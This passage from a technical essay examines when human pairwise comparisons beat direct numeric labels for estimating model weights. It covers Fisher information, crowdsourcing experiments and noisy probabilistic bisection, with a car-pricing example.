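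An exponent of $1/2$ could come from a pool of managers with very unequal skill. Suppose all of them have typical errors below $10,000, one in ten has a typical error below $100, and one in a hundred has a typical error below $1. If skill follows this pattern throughout, the pool's average advantage shrinks with the square root of the distance. A manufacturer who wants to be within $500 needs the pattern to hold only down to about $500, so an exponent below 1 could be a fair description over the range that matters, even if it fails at smaller distances.

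Knowing the sign of a weight doesn't lower $\kappa$. Cao and Bayati use a price weight with the wrong sign as an example of how precise human comparisons can be. Suppose the true weight is again −0.5. If the midpoint is 0.2, an economist who knows only the sign will correctly say "lower" every time. If the midpoint is −0.3, both candidates can be negative, and the economist has to guess. The economist knows exactly which side of zero the weight is on, but the true weight is half a unit from zero. If the weight could initially be anywhere between −1 and 1, knowing the sign halves the range, as one infallible comparison at zero would. To be more precise, the economist has to know how strongly buyers respond to price.

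The exception is a weight whose true value is zero. An expert who knows that paint code has no effect can give the right direction however far the model's weight is from zero, but deleting the feature would be easier.

### The information in one answer

To weigh a comparison against a label, we need a common measure. *Fisher information* measures how strongly the probabilities of the possible observations depend on the unknown value. If the unknown value is $t^*$ and an observation $y$ has probability or density $p(y)$, the information is

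$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial t^*}\log p(y)\right)^2\right].$$

Information from independent observations adds up, and if the total is $I$, the smallest achievable standard error in large samples is $1/\sqrt{I}$. A label with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$ provides $1/\sigma^2$ of information, so $n$ labels give a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

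For a comparison, let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator prefers the upper candidate and $p'$ the rate at which $p$ changes as the truth moves. The information is then

$$I = \frac{(p')^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

Cao and Bayati don't calculate the information in a single answer, but it follows quickly from their model. Under absolute error, with the truth between the candidates and the midpoint at $t$,

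$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(t^*-t)/\gamma}}, \qquad p' = \frac{2p(1-p)}{\gamma}, \qquad I = \frac{4p(1-p)}{\gamma^2}.$$

Near the truth, $p$ is about $1/2$, so a comparison carries about $1/\gamma^2$.

If the comparison records only which side of the midpoint a label falls on, and the midpoint is near the true value, then $p'$ is the height of the normal curve at its centre, $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, and $p(1-p)$ is $1/4$. The information from the comparison is therefore $2/(\pi\sigma^2)$, about 64% of the information in the label itself.

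| Observation | Information near the truth | Worth in labels if $\sigma$ = $10,000 and $\gamma$ = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One label | $1/\sigma^2$ | 1 |
| One comparison under absolute error | $1/\gamma^2$ | 4 |
| One comparison made by consulting a label | $2/(\pi\sigma^2)$ | 0.64 |

The 64% is a known result. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) derives the same fraction for a physical reading cut at a threshold. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no other way of reducing a normally distributed reading to one yes-or-no answer preserves a larger fraction. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) extends the limit to a wider class of symmetric, single-peaked errors, but the fraction depends on their shape and is 75% for logistic errors.

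When labels are this noisy, most of the detail in a survey answer of "$43,000" is noise, so it is much less of an improvement on a plain "lower" than it looks. About 157 yes-or-no answers are worth 100 labels if the midpoint they compare against is close to the truth, which makes each answer worth about 64% of a label. That share falls to 58% when the midpoint is half a standard deviation from the truth, and to 13% at two standard deviations. The 2017 paper reaches the 64% limit with an adaptive procedure, in which earlier answers determine what each later one records.

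Fisher information is a poor measure of what a comparison is worth at the start of a search. Under absolute error, when the truth lies outside the range between the two candidates, the evaluator's accuracy doesn't depend on how far away the truth is, so the Fisher information is zero. But the answer still points in the right direction more often than not. The figures in the table apply later, when the search is close to the truth and needs many answers to make progress.

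### One error or two

The value $1/\gamma^2$ is odd because it can make a yes-or-no comparison worth more than a label. A Gumbel error of scale $\gamma$ has a standard deviation of about $1.28\gamma$, so if an evaluator's errors have the same standard deviation as a label's, the formula makes each comparison worth about 1.6 labels.

This happens because the evaluator in the model makes two independent errors, one for each candidate, and so in effect observes the truth twice. When the truth moves up by a dollar, one candidate's distance grows by a dollar and the other's shrinks by the same amount, so the difference between the distances changes by two dollars. The standard deviation of the combined error grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

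A manager who compares both predictions with one price in mind has only a single noisy estimate to work from. If that price has a standard deviation of $\tau$, a comparison carries $2/(\pi\tau^2)$ of information, which is more than a label carries only if $\tau$ is less than about 80% of $\sigma$. For evaluators with equally large errors, the two accounts differ by a factor of about 2.6 in what a comparison is worth.

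The second account also shows when to ask a manager for a comparison rather than a price. Suppose the private price has a standard deviation of $4,000. A comparison is then worth as much as a label with a standard deviation of about $5,000. Asking for the price is better unless the manager adds at least $3,000 of independent error when stating it. Rounding to the nearest $5,000 adds only about $1,400, so the rest would have to come from anchoring or carelessness.

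### A constant factor

Shah and colleagues study a different setting, where evaluators either score $d$ items or compare pairs from a list fixed in advance. With $n$ observations, the squared error is proportional to $d/n$ for both methods. Once $n$ is large enough for their result to apply, which method is better depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how widely the items differ in quality, not on $n$ or $d$. Their upper and lower limits on the error from comparisons have different constants, so their result doesn't show which method is better when the two noise levels are similar.

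The same holds for Cao and Bayati's evaluator when $\kappa$ is 1. When the midpoint is near the truth, each comparison is worth $(\sigma/\gamma)^2$ labels, whether the distance is $100 or $10. If labels have a $\sigma$ of $10,000, one comparison by a manager with a $\gamma$ of $5,000 replaces four labels, and one by a manager with a $\gamma$ of $20,000 replaces a quarter of a label. Asking for more precision raises the number of labels and comparisons needed by the same factor.

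When $\kappa$ is below 1, a comparison is worth more labels as the search gets closer to the truth. By the same calculation, an answer from the manager in the earlier table with $\kappa = 1/2$ is worth about one label at $1,000 from the truth, 10 labels at $100 and 100 labels at $10. The advantage of comparisons therefore grows with precision only if evaluators' accuracy falls more slowly than the smooth models predict. With $\kappa = 1$, comparisons can still be better value, but only by a fixed factor that depends on $\gamma$, $\sigma$ and the price of each kind of answer.

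## Whether people compare more accurately than they score

How many labels a comparison can replace depends on how noisy people are when they give a number and how noisy they are when they choose. It is tempting to say that nobody needs to measure this, because scores can always be turned into comparisons and not the other way round. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the *data processing inequality*. If $T$ stands for the true values, $S$ for people's scores, and $C$ for comparisons that someone works out from those scores and nothing else, then

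$$I(T;C) \le I(T;S),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing the scores can lose information about the truth but can't add any.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, reply that the theorem doesn't apply here, because people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. A person can see that one circle is bigger than another without knowing what share of the page either one fills. Even someone who silently estimates both sizes can lose accuracy when turning an impression into a percentage, which they don't have to do when comparing.

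### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues gave each of seven tasks to 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. In the scoring version, people typed a number for every item. In the comparison version, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. To make the versions comparable, the researchers checked which of two consecutive typed answers from the same person was larger and counted a tie as half an error.

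| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating ten advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of 25 circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in eight paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in ten photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between 16 pairs of cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
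| Frequencies of ten piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of 20 image-search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In all seven tasks, people made fewer errors and finished sooner when they compared than when they scored. But only about fifty people did each version, so the gaps of two to six percentage points could be due to chance. The gaps for circles, distances and piano notes are much harder to attribute to chance.

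Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the figures for those two tasks are the share of answers that disagreed with each other, and they aren't comparable with the figures for the other five. If the researchers counted disagreements between pairs of people, and people err independently, 29% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 18%. A bias that everyone shares wouldn't cause disagreement, so these figures would miss it.

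The test favors scoring in one respect, because each ordering uses two numbers from the same person. Differences in how people use a scale, which are a common argument for comparisons, therefore can't cause errors here. Someone who overestimates every distance by 30% still puts the distances in the right order. Yet the orderings were wrong 46% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin, so people's estimates must have been erratic from one question to the next.

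The times are for a whole task, so they would make comparisons look faster than they are if the people comparing had fewer questions to answer. This is unlikely to explain the difference for distances. Shah and colleagues later use the comparisons to estimate the relative positions of all 16 distances, which requires at least 15 pairs to link all the items. If everyone saw the same pairs, a comparison took less than 6 seconds and an estimate took 19. Workers in this experiment earned 20 cents for either version, so the researchers didn't pay less for the faster answers.

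These comparisons are between two items, though, while those in Cao and Bayati's theory are between two possible values for one item. People can judge which of two pairs of cities is further apart without thinking in miles, but a manager who chooses between $52,000 and $41,000 for a car needs a sense of what it is worth in dollars. Much of the difficulty of scoring in the distance task is knowing roughly how far 800 miles is, and that difficulty would remain if people had to choose between 800 and 1,100 miles for a single pair of cities.

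### How much lower the error has to be

Comparisons can have fewer errors per answer and still be the worse choice, because scores also contain information about how far apart two items are. To evaluate both methods, Shah and colleagues assume that each of $d$ items has a true quality. A score is an item's quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A comparison records only whether the difference between two items' qualities, plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, is positive or negative.

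They then ask how small the average squared error per item can be in the worst case, given the best possible method of estimation and $n$ answers spread evenly over the items or pairs. This is the *minimax* error. For large enough $n$ it is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \ \text{ for scores,} \qquad \text{and between } \ 0.0008\,q\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \ \text{ and } \ \frac{5}{q^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \ \text{ for comparisons.}$$

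Here $q$ is the chance of getting the easiest possible pair right times the chance of getting it wrong, so it is at most 1/4. Both errors are again proportional to $d/n$, so the choice depends on the two noise levels and, through $q$, on how widely the items differ.

The formula is little help in finding the break-even point because almost any real task falls between its limits. The limits are closest together when $q$ is 1/4. Even then, $\sigma_o$ must be less than about a ninth of $\sigma_c$ for the formula to guarantee that comparisons are better, and more than about 70 times $\sigma_c$ for it to guarantee that scores are better.

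The simplest case is two items of nearly equal quality. If half the $n$ answers score one item and half score the other, the variance of the estimated difference is $4\sigma_c^2/n$. With comparisons it is $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sigma_o^2/n$, because a yes-or-no answer near a tie keeps 64% of the information. Comparisons are therefore more accurate whenever $\sigma_o$ is below about $1.6\,\sigma_c$. This condition is fairly easy to meet. A person who privately scores both items with the same error as a scorer, and reports only which is higher, meets it with a $\sigma_o$ of $1.4\,\sigma_c$, because each answer draws on two private scores.

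The choice of pairs also matters. If the items are split into two equal groups, and people compare items within each group but only one pair across the groups, the estimated distance between the groups depends on that pair. The 2015 paper by Shah and colleagues proves that, with $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, the total squared error then grows at least as fast as $d^3/n$, while it grows as $d^2/n$ if people compare all pairs.

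The 2014 experiments also tested pooled answers for spelling, distances and piano notes. The researchers drew five scorers and five comparers at random, estimated all the items from each group's answers, and repeated this 100 times. They rescaled each set of estimates, and the true values, to run from −1 to 1.

| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Rank correlation, comparing | Rank correlation, scoring |
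|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Comparisons do better on it in all three tasks, as expected, since the comparers were asked about order. For spelling, scoring has a slightly lower squared error. Shah and colleagues take this to support their theory, because the two error rates were close in that task. But the difference is only 0.008, which is effectively a tie when the results varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.21. The spelling scorers also took more than three times as long. If people were paid by time, the same money would pay for three or four times as many comparers, and comparisons would probably have the lower squared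 error for spelling too.

Only the distance comparisons give good estimates. If the true values were evenly spaced from −1 to 1, answering "the middle" for every item would give a squared error of around 0.4, and most of the figures in the table are close to that. Pooling five people's distance scores gave a rank correlation of 0.085, which means that about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. This is strange because it is as bad as one person alone, and averaging should have helped if the errors were moderate and independent. Perhaps a few extreme answers dominated the averages, in which case taking the median of the five would have made scoring look better.

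Stretching the estimates also hides the fact that comparisons between items don't provide a scale. They show only where the items stand relative to each other. If every city were 500 miles further from every other, people would give the same answers about which pair is further apart, so someone still has to supply the scale in miles. Cao and Bayati's kind of comparison doesn't have this problem, because the options are numbers, but it requires people to think in numbers.

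### Choosing between two counts of dots

Cao and Bayati tested their own kind of comparison, also on Mechanical Turk. One group saw a square filled with dots and typed how many there were. The other group saw the square with two numbers and picked the number closer to the true count. One question showed 32 dots with the options 55 and 35. A harder one showed 36 dots with the options 45 and 25, which are off by 9 and 11. The experiment had 50 tasks and 500 answers in total.

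To the choices they fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tilde\lambda r^{\kappa}}},$$

where $r$ is the distance from the midpoint of the two options to the true count. The slope $\tilde\lambda$ came out at 0.132 and the accuracy-decay exponent $\kappa$ at 0.328. From the typed answers they estimated a label noise $\sigma$ of 29.7.

These figures describe people who are bad at choosing. At a distance of 10 the curve gives

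$$\tilde\lambda r^\kappa = 0.132 \times 10^{0.328} \approx 0.28,$$

which is an accuracy of 57%. For the square with 32 dots, it predicts that only 58% of people would pick 35 over 55. We can compare this with what would happen if people typed an estimate and a computer then picked whichever option was closer to it. If the estimates were normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 29.7, the two methods would do this well:

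| Distance from midpoint to truth | Choosing, by the fitted curve | Picking the option closer to a typed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 51% |
| 3 | 55% | 54% |
| 10 | 57% | 63% |
| 30 | 60% | 84% |

People would have been more accurate estimating than comparing, except on the closest questions. This is the reverse of what Shah and colleagues found, and it fits the suspicion that choosing between two numbers is harder than choosing between two things. Inattentive workers could also explain it, since someone who clicks at random is right only half the time, even on easy questions.

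The normal distribution describes the typed answers poorly, however. With 32 dots, it would make about one answer in seven negative. A few enormous overestimates probably account for much of the 29.7. If so, most people's answers were closer to the truth than the last column implies, the typed estimates would do even better on close questions, and a median would need fewer labels than an average.

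If we take the fitted values at face value, we can compare how many labels and how many comparisons are needed to reach a given precision $\varepsilon$. Averaging takes about $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. At a distance of $\varepsilon$ from the truth, the evaluator's advantage over chance is about $\tilde\lambda\varepsilon^\kappa/4$, so it takes about $4/(\tilde\lambda^2\varepsilon^{2\kappa})$ comparisons for the expected majority to be one standard deviation above an even split.

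| Precision | Labels | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 51 |
| 5 | 35 | 80 |
| 2.7 | 121 | 120 |
| 1 | 880 | 230 |
| 0.3 | 9,780 | 506 |

In the table, comparisons do better than scores only below a precision of about 2.7. The real break-even point is lower because the table leaves out the logarithmic factors, which account for the questions asked while searching for the true value and the repetitions needed for high confidence.

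It is also very uncertain. Cao and Bayati report a variance of 0.061 for $\kappa$, which is a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the data are compatible with almost anything from 0 to 0.8. The slope has a standard deviation of about 0.08 and is less than two standard deviations from zero, where people would be guessing. Moving the slope alone by one standard deviation in either direction puts the break-even point anywhere between 0.7 and 5.4. (The two estimates probably move in opposite directions, so the curve as a whole may be better determined than either number.)

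Cao and Bayati make a much stronger claim, that one comparison in this task is worth roughly 5 to 40 direct estimates. They simulated the two-stage method with the fitted values and found that its median error was 45% of the error of pure supervised learning at a target precision of 4.3%, and 16% at a target of 0.3%. Error from labels falls with the square root of their number, so supervised learning would need about 5 and 39 times as many labels to match those results. At the 4.3% target, the rough calculation above favours labels instead. The results probably differ because the simulated search overshot its target and ended at an error below 1%, where the fitted curve favours comparisons.

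No worker answered the sequence of questions that the method requires. Cao and Bayati explain that this would have been expensive, and hard to organise because each question depends on earlier answers. They also write that the advantage is "not an artifact of the modeling assumptions", but a simulation from the fitted model can't support that claim. The factor of about 40 depends on extending the curve to distances of around 0.3 or less. If the numbers are counts of dots, the midpoint of any two is a whole or half number, so it must be at least half a dot from the truth unless the question is a tie. If accuracy at distances below one dot fell in proportion to distance, as the smooth models of evaluators predict, a comparison would never be worth more than about four labels.

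The units are also inconsistent. Participants counted dots, but the appendix describes the second group as estimating a "percentage of total area" and states the precision in per cent. Perhaps an earlier version of the task was about areas. If the comparisons were analysed in one unit and the labels in another, the break-even point is meaningless.

Cao and Bayati's design differs from the theory in two more ways. They varied how far apart the options were in quality, while $\kappa$ describes what happens when the candidate gap stays fixed and only the midpoint moves. Their $\sigma$ also includes any bias that people share, which more labels wouldn't remove.

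Their later test with language models doesn't settle the question either. The models chose correctly between crowdfunding forecasts 52% to 70% of the time, but there is no matching figure for how accurately the same models would have forecast the sums themselves.

### When ratings are biased

*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where people's scores are distorted as well as subject to random error. A learner must use a fixed record of human feedback to choose an action in each situation, as a chatbot must choose a reply. People give an action with true reward $r$ an average rating of $\bar h(r)$, where $\bar h$ is a distortion that always gives a better action a higher average rating.

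In their main example, an action worth $r$ on a scale from 0 to 1 gets an average rating of $\bar h(r) = r^2$. An action worth 0.1 averages 0.01 and one worth 0.3 averages 0.09, so raters with strong opinions give poor actions similar ratings, and the differences are hard to detect in the noise. Even when the record covers every action equally, the reward the learner loses by choosing badly shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/4}$ in the worst case, so halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings.

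Learning from ratings can be worse when the data include few ratings of some bad actions. A standard precaution is to subtract a penalty from the average rating of any action with few ratings. Ji and colleagues prove that when extreme ratings are more common than in a bell curve, a learner that sets this penalty from the variance of the ratings can keep choosing a bad action, however much data it has overall. A learner that knows the full distribution of the noise avoids this failure but still learns slowly because of the distortion.

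The first result for comparisons assumes that people choose according to the true rewards, following the Bradley-Terry model. The loss then shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes only four times as many answers. But this setup favors comparisons, because it assumes that only the ratings are distorted.

Ji and colleagues therefore apply the same distortion to both ratings and comparisons. With one situation and two actions, they find that the number of ratings needed is less than $0.25\,\sigma^2$ times the number of comparisons, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the ratings. Ratings then need less data whenever $\sigma$ is 2 or less, and 2 is a great deal of noise on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact threshold is doubtful, because a direct calculation for two actions with similar rewards gives a ratio close to $\sigma^2$, which would put the break-even point at 1. That would still be a lot of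 noise, so the difference doesn't change their conclusion that comparisons have no provable advantage when they are as biased and uncertain as ratings.

The meaning of "equally uncertain" depends on the model, though. In this model, the evaluator's random error has a fixed scale of 1 and the rewards differ by at most 1, so evaluators can pick the better action at most 73% of the time. People comparing circles were right 94% of the time, and a developer with evaluators that accurate shouldn't expect ratings to work better than comparisons.

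Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people's choices probably contain less bias and uncertainty than their ratings. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because comparisons could also succeed by being quicker and cheaper to collect. Their goal also differs from the car manufacturer's. Choosing the best action requires only the correct order, which a distortion like $r^2$ preserves. The car manufacturer wants the price itself, and a distorted sense of value leads to the wrong price whether people choose between options or type a number.

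Switching to comparisons protects against anchors in the question, but people can also bring anchors with them. Cao and Bayati expect anchoring to disappear when people choose, but the options on the screen are prices too and could act as anchors. Suppose a car is worth $43,000, the options are $52,000 and $41,000, and the manager's belief moves 20% of the way towards their midpoint of $46,500. The manager then believes the car is worth $43,700, which is still below the midpoint, and correctly picks $41,000. A pull towards the midpoint weakens the preference but can't reverse it. If the anchor is instead a $65,000 car that the manager saw that morning, moving 20% of the way towards it raises the belief to $47,400, and the manager picks $52,000.

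## Turning comparisons into an estimate: bisection with unreliable answers

One comparison shows the manufacturer only whether to look higher or lower. Getting a number takes a series of comparisons, which Cao and Bayati choose by *bisection*, the method people use to guess a number between 1 and 100.

Suppose at first that the evaluator never makes a mistake, and that a weight lies somewhere between −1 and 1. The search starts at the midpoint, 0. The evaluator sees one candidate a little below 0 and another equally far above it, and picks the one closer to the truth. If that is the upper one, the weight must be above 0, so the developer discards the lower half of the interval and asks next about 0.5. The search ends when the remaining interval is at most $2\varepsilon$ long, because its midpoint is then within $\varepsilon$ of every point in it. If the interval initially extends $B$ on either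 side of its midpoint, this takes

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{B}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil \text{ questions,}$$

which is 7 for a precision of 0.01 and 10 for a precision of 0.001. Labels would have to become a hundred times as numerous for the same tenfold gain. The candidate gap doesn't matter here, since a perfect evaluator notices any difference in quality.

With real evaluators, one wrong answer can make the developer discard the half that contains the true weight. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time. A wrong answer does more damage the further the question is from the true weight. After a wrong answer at 0, every later correct answer moves the search back towards 0, so the estimate ends up close to 0. If the true weight is 0.6, the estimate is then off by about 0.6, but if the true weight is 0.005, the mistake hardly matters. Evaluators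 make most of their mistakes on questions close to the true weight, where the resulting error is smallest.

### Moving probability instead of discarding it

Horstein (1963), in *Sequential transmission using noiseless feedback*, studied a similar problem in telecommunications. A sender transmits bits over a channel that flips some of them, but can see what arrived and choose the next bit accordingly. In the pricing problem, the evaluator corresponds to the sender, and the evaluator's mistakes correspond to the flipped bits.

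This work led to *probabilistic bisection*. The developer keeps a probability distribution over the possible values and always asks about its median. After each answer, the developer multiplies the density on the preferred side by $2w$ and the density on the other side by $2(1-w)$, where the update weight $w$ is between one half and one.

For example, suppose the distribution is uniform on $[0, 1]$, the evaluator says "higher" at 0.5, and $w$ is 0.75. The density becomes 1.5 above 0.5 and 0.5 below it, so the upper half now holds 75% of the probability. The new median is the point $x$ where

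$$0.25 + 1.5\,(x - 0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \text{so } x \approx 0.667.$$

The median moves to 0.778 if the evaluator says "higher" again, and back to 0.556 if the evaluator says "lower". A wrong answer therefore slows the search, but later answers can undo its effect.

Asking at the median makes each answer as uncertain in advance as possible. *Twenty questions with noise* shows that this is also a good long-term plan, because a generalised form of Horstein's policy minimises the average uncertainty, measured by entropy, that remains after a set number of questions.

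When accuracy is fixed at $p$, each answer carries at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, the same quantity that *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) uses to count the comparisons needed to sort a list. Narrowing the interval from $[-1, 1]$ to a width of 0.02 takes 6.64 bits. That means roughly 35 answers at 75% accuracy, 230 at 60% and 23,000 at 51%. Shayevitz and Feder later proved that Horstein's scheme transmits at the highest rate the channel allows, as *Causal Posterior Matching and its Applications* (2020) recounts. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* gives an algorithm that comes close to the best possible count for a related search through a long list.

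All this assumes that the developer knows the evaluator's accuracy and that it stays the same. Under most models of an evaluator, accuracy falls towards 50% as the value being tested approaches the true one. If the developer kept using a weight of 0.75 when the answers had become coin flips, the distribution would still narrow by 0.19 bits per answer on average, the same rate as with an evaluator who is right 75% of the time, and the developer would end up confident in a value picked by chance.

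### Repeating a question until the tally decides

Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, solve this by asking each question many times and updating the distribution only once the answers clearly favour one side. Cao and Bayati take over this design and add a limit on the number of repeats. Their algorithm runs as follows:

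1. Take the median of the current distribution as the query point, and show evaluators the two candidates on either side of it.
2. Repeat the question, adding 1 to a tally for each "higher" and subtracting 1 for each "lower".
3. If the tally reaches a boundary, move probability in that direction and go back to step 1.
4. If the number of answers reaches a cap first, stop and report the query point as the estimate.
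5. If the tally has decided a set number $K$ of query points, stop and report the median.

The boundary in step 3 has to grow. If evaluators are guessing, the tally after $m$ answers is typically around $\sqrt{m}$ in size, so it would eventually cross any fixed boundary by chance. A developer who checks after every answer and stops at the first "significant" result makes this mistake. Cao and Bayati's boundary is

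$$\sqrt{2m\log\frac{m+1}{\eta}},$$

which grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{m}$. A guessing evaluator's tally has a chance of at most $\eta$ of ever reaching it, on either side. If evaluators are even slightly better than chance, their tally grows in proportion to $m$ and is certain to reach the boundary in the end. Statisticians call this a *test of power one*. With $\eta = 0.1$, the test picks the wrong direction at most 5% of the time, and the tally has to look like this:

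| Answers so far | Lead needed | Share on the winning side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 38 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 136 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 480 | 52% |

Even a perfect evaluator has to answer each question ten times, because the method doesn't require the developer to know the evaluator's accuracy in advance. Every decision is now right at least 95% of the time, whether the question was easy or hard, so an update weight of 0.75 is safe. The proof requires a weight below 0.95. Because this weight understates how reliable the decisions are, the distribution is no longer a true Bayesian posterior, but it still concentrates on the right value.

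Let the evaluator's *margin* $\mu$ be the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is 0.2 at 60% accuracy. The tally then grows by about $\mu$ per answer, and it meets the boundary after roughly $2\log((m+1)/\eta)/\mu^2$ answers. For a manager with an expertise scale $\gamma$ of $5,000, who judges by absolute error and sees candidates $10,000 apart, this gives:

| Distance from query point to truth | Accuracy | Answers before the tally decides |
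|---|---|---|
| $5,000 or more | 88% | 18 |
| $2,000 | 69% | 95 |
| $1,000 | 60% | 430 |
| $500 | 55% | 2,000 |
| $100 | 51% | 67,000 |

### What an undecided tally means

The table shows why step 4 is needed. As a search succeeds, its query points get closer to the truth, and testing a point $100 away would use 67,000 answers to improve an estimate that was already good enough. If a query point landed exactly on the truth, the test might never end.

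Cao and Bayati therefore treat an undecided tally as evidence that the query point is close to the truth. Let $g$ be the smallest expected margin per answer at any query point more than $\varepsilon$ from the truth. The cap is long enough that the boundary has fallen below $g/2$ per answer when the cap is reached, so a tally still undecided then has an average margin below $g/2$. At a query point more than $\varepsilon$ from the truth, $m$ independent answers would average that low with probability at most $e^{-mg^2/8}$. The cap makes this probability small enough that such an error is unlikely at any of the $K$ query points, so a query point that is still undecided is very probably within $\varepsilon$ of the truth.

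For the manager in the table and a precision of $500, $g$ is about 0.1 and the cap is about 9,200 answers. The theorem's own constants are more conservative and would give a cap of around 84,000.

To set the cap, the developer has to know how accurate evaluators are at a distance of $\varepsilon$, which Frazier and colleagues' version doesn't require. If the developer believes that managers are right 70% of the time at a distance of $500, but they are really right 55% of the time, the cap drops to about 420 answers, and a query point $1,000 from the truth has roughly an even chance of ending the search. Cao and Bayati suggest estimating accuracy from a small pilot, but this provides little information about accuracy close to the truth, where it is only just above 50%.

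Evaluators can also be undecided even when the query point is far from the truth. Managers who have no idea what a faster on-board computer is worth will split evenly over any two prices for it. The algorithm would then stop at its first query point and report the starting value as correct to within $\varepsilon$. Cao and Bayati exclude this case by assuming that evaluators have some margin everywhere except at the truth.

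### The total number of answers

Cao and Bayati prove three results for a single unknown value. One is that the number of query points grows only as $\log(1/(\varepsilon\delta))$, because every decision is right with at least a fixed probability and so increases the density around the truth by a roughly constant factor. By a rough calculation with a weight of 0.75, narrowing $[-1, 1]$ to a precision of 0.01 takes about 13 query points, compared with 7 for a perfect evaluator. The theorem doesn't give values for its constants, so a developer who needs a number for $K$ would have to find it by simulation.

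At a distance of $\varepsilon$, the evaluator's margin is about $\varepsilon^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the accuracy-decay exponent. Detecting a margin takes a number of answers proportional to one over its square, so each query point needs at most on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2\kappa}$ repeats, up to logarithmic factors. Bisection needs only a logarithmic number of query points, so the total is of the same order. With $\kappa = 1$, ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many answers, just as it does with labels. With $\kappa = 1/2$, it takes about ten times as many.

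If accuracy never falls below a fixed level above one half, the number of repeats per query point stops growing, and the total number of answers grows almost logarithmically as the target precision gets finer. With a minimum accuracy of 60%, each query point needs at most about 420 answers. Reaching a precision of 0.01 then takes around 5,000 answers, and reaching 0.001 takes fewer than 3,000 more. Frazier and colleagues had already proved that the error shrinks exponentially in this case, and their example is detecting an edge in an image. Brightness can jump at an edge, so a reading just to one side is as informative as one further away, but a buyer's sense of what a car is worth is unlikely to jump like that.

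Most of the method comes from Frazier and colleagues, including the boundary and the argument about query points. They also treat the decay of accuracy towards 50% at length, although Cao and Bayati list it as one of their own additions. Frazier and colleagues' main result on the total number of answers needed covers accuracy that falls no faster than in proportion to distance, which is the case $\kappa = 1$. Cao and Bayati add the dependence on other values of $\kappa$, the cap, and a guarantee for a finite number of answers. Frazier and colleagues describe only how the error behaves in the long run.

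After $T$ answers in total, the long-run error of Frazier and colleagues' bisection method is at most of order $T^{-1/2+\epsilon}$ for any small positive $\epsilon$. The older method of *stochastic approximation*, which moves the estimate a little after every answer and makes the steps smaller over time, does slightly better, with an error of order $T^{-1/2}$. Frazier and colleagues prove that bisection with their test can't match this rate when accuracy falls in proportion to distance. They still recommend bisection, partly because it shows how uncertain the estimate is and partly because stochastic approximation slows down badly if the step sizes are wrong.

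The loss is bigger at realistic sample sizes than those rates suggest. Near the truth, one answer from the manager in the table gives as much information as four labels with a $\sigma$ of $10,000. Coming within $500 of the truth with 95% confidence takes 1,540 labels, so an ideal method would need about 385 comparisons. Bisection can use 2,000 answers to decide one query point $500 from the truth, and 9,200 on one that stays undecided. It is wasteful because it keeps only the direction from each long run of answers. A decision after about 430 answers suggests that the truth is further from the query point than a decision after 2,000 does, but the algorithm moves the same amount of probability in both cases.

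Frazier and colleagues recover some of this information by averaging all the query points, with more weight on those where the test ran longest, since these are probably closest to the truth. In their crowdfunding experiment, Cao and Bayati drop the repeats and update the distribution after every comparison. This is sensible with a small budget, but their theorems don't cover it.

### From one value to several weights

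The manufacturer has about six weights to refine. The obvious plan is to refine them one at a time, starting each search from an interval around the first-stage estimate. If Lasso has worked as the theory predicts, each interval contains the true weight. If an interval doesn't contain the true weight, the search can get no closer to it than the interval's edge.

For the combined error of $s$ weights to be at most $\varepsilon$, each weight has to be accurate to within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{s}$. The number of comparisons therefore grows as $s^{1+\kappa}/\varepsilon^{2\kappa}$. With $\kappa = 1$, six weights require about 36 times as many comparisons as one, and fifty would require 2,500 times as many.

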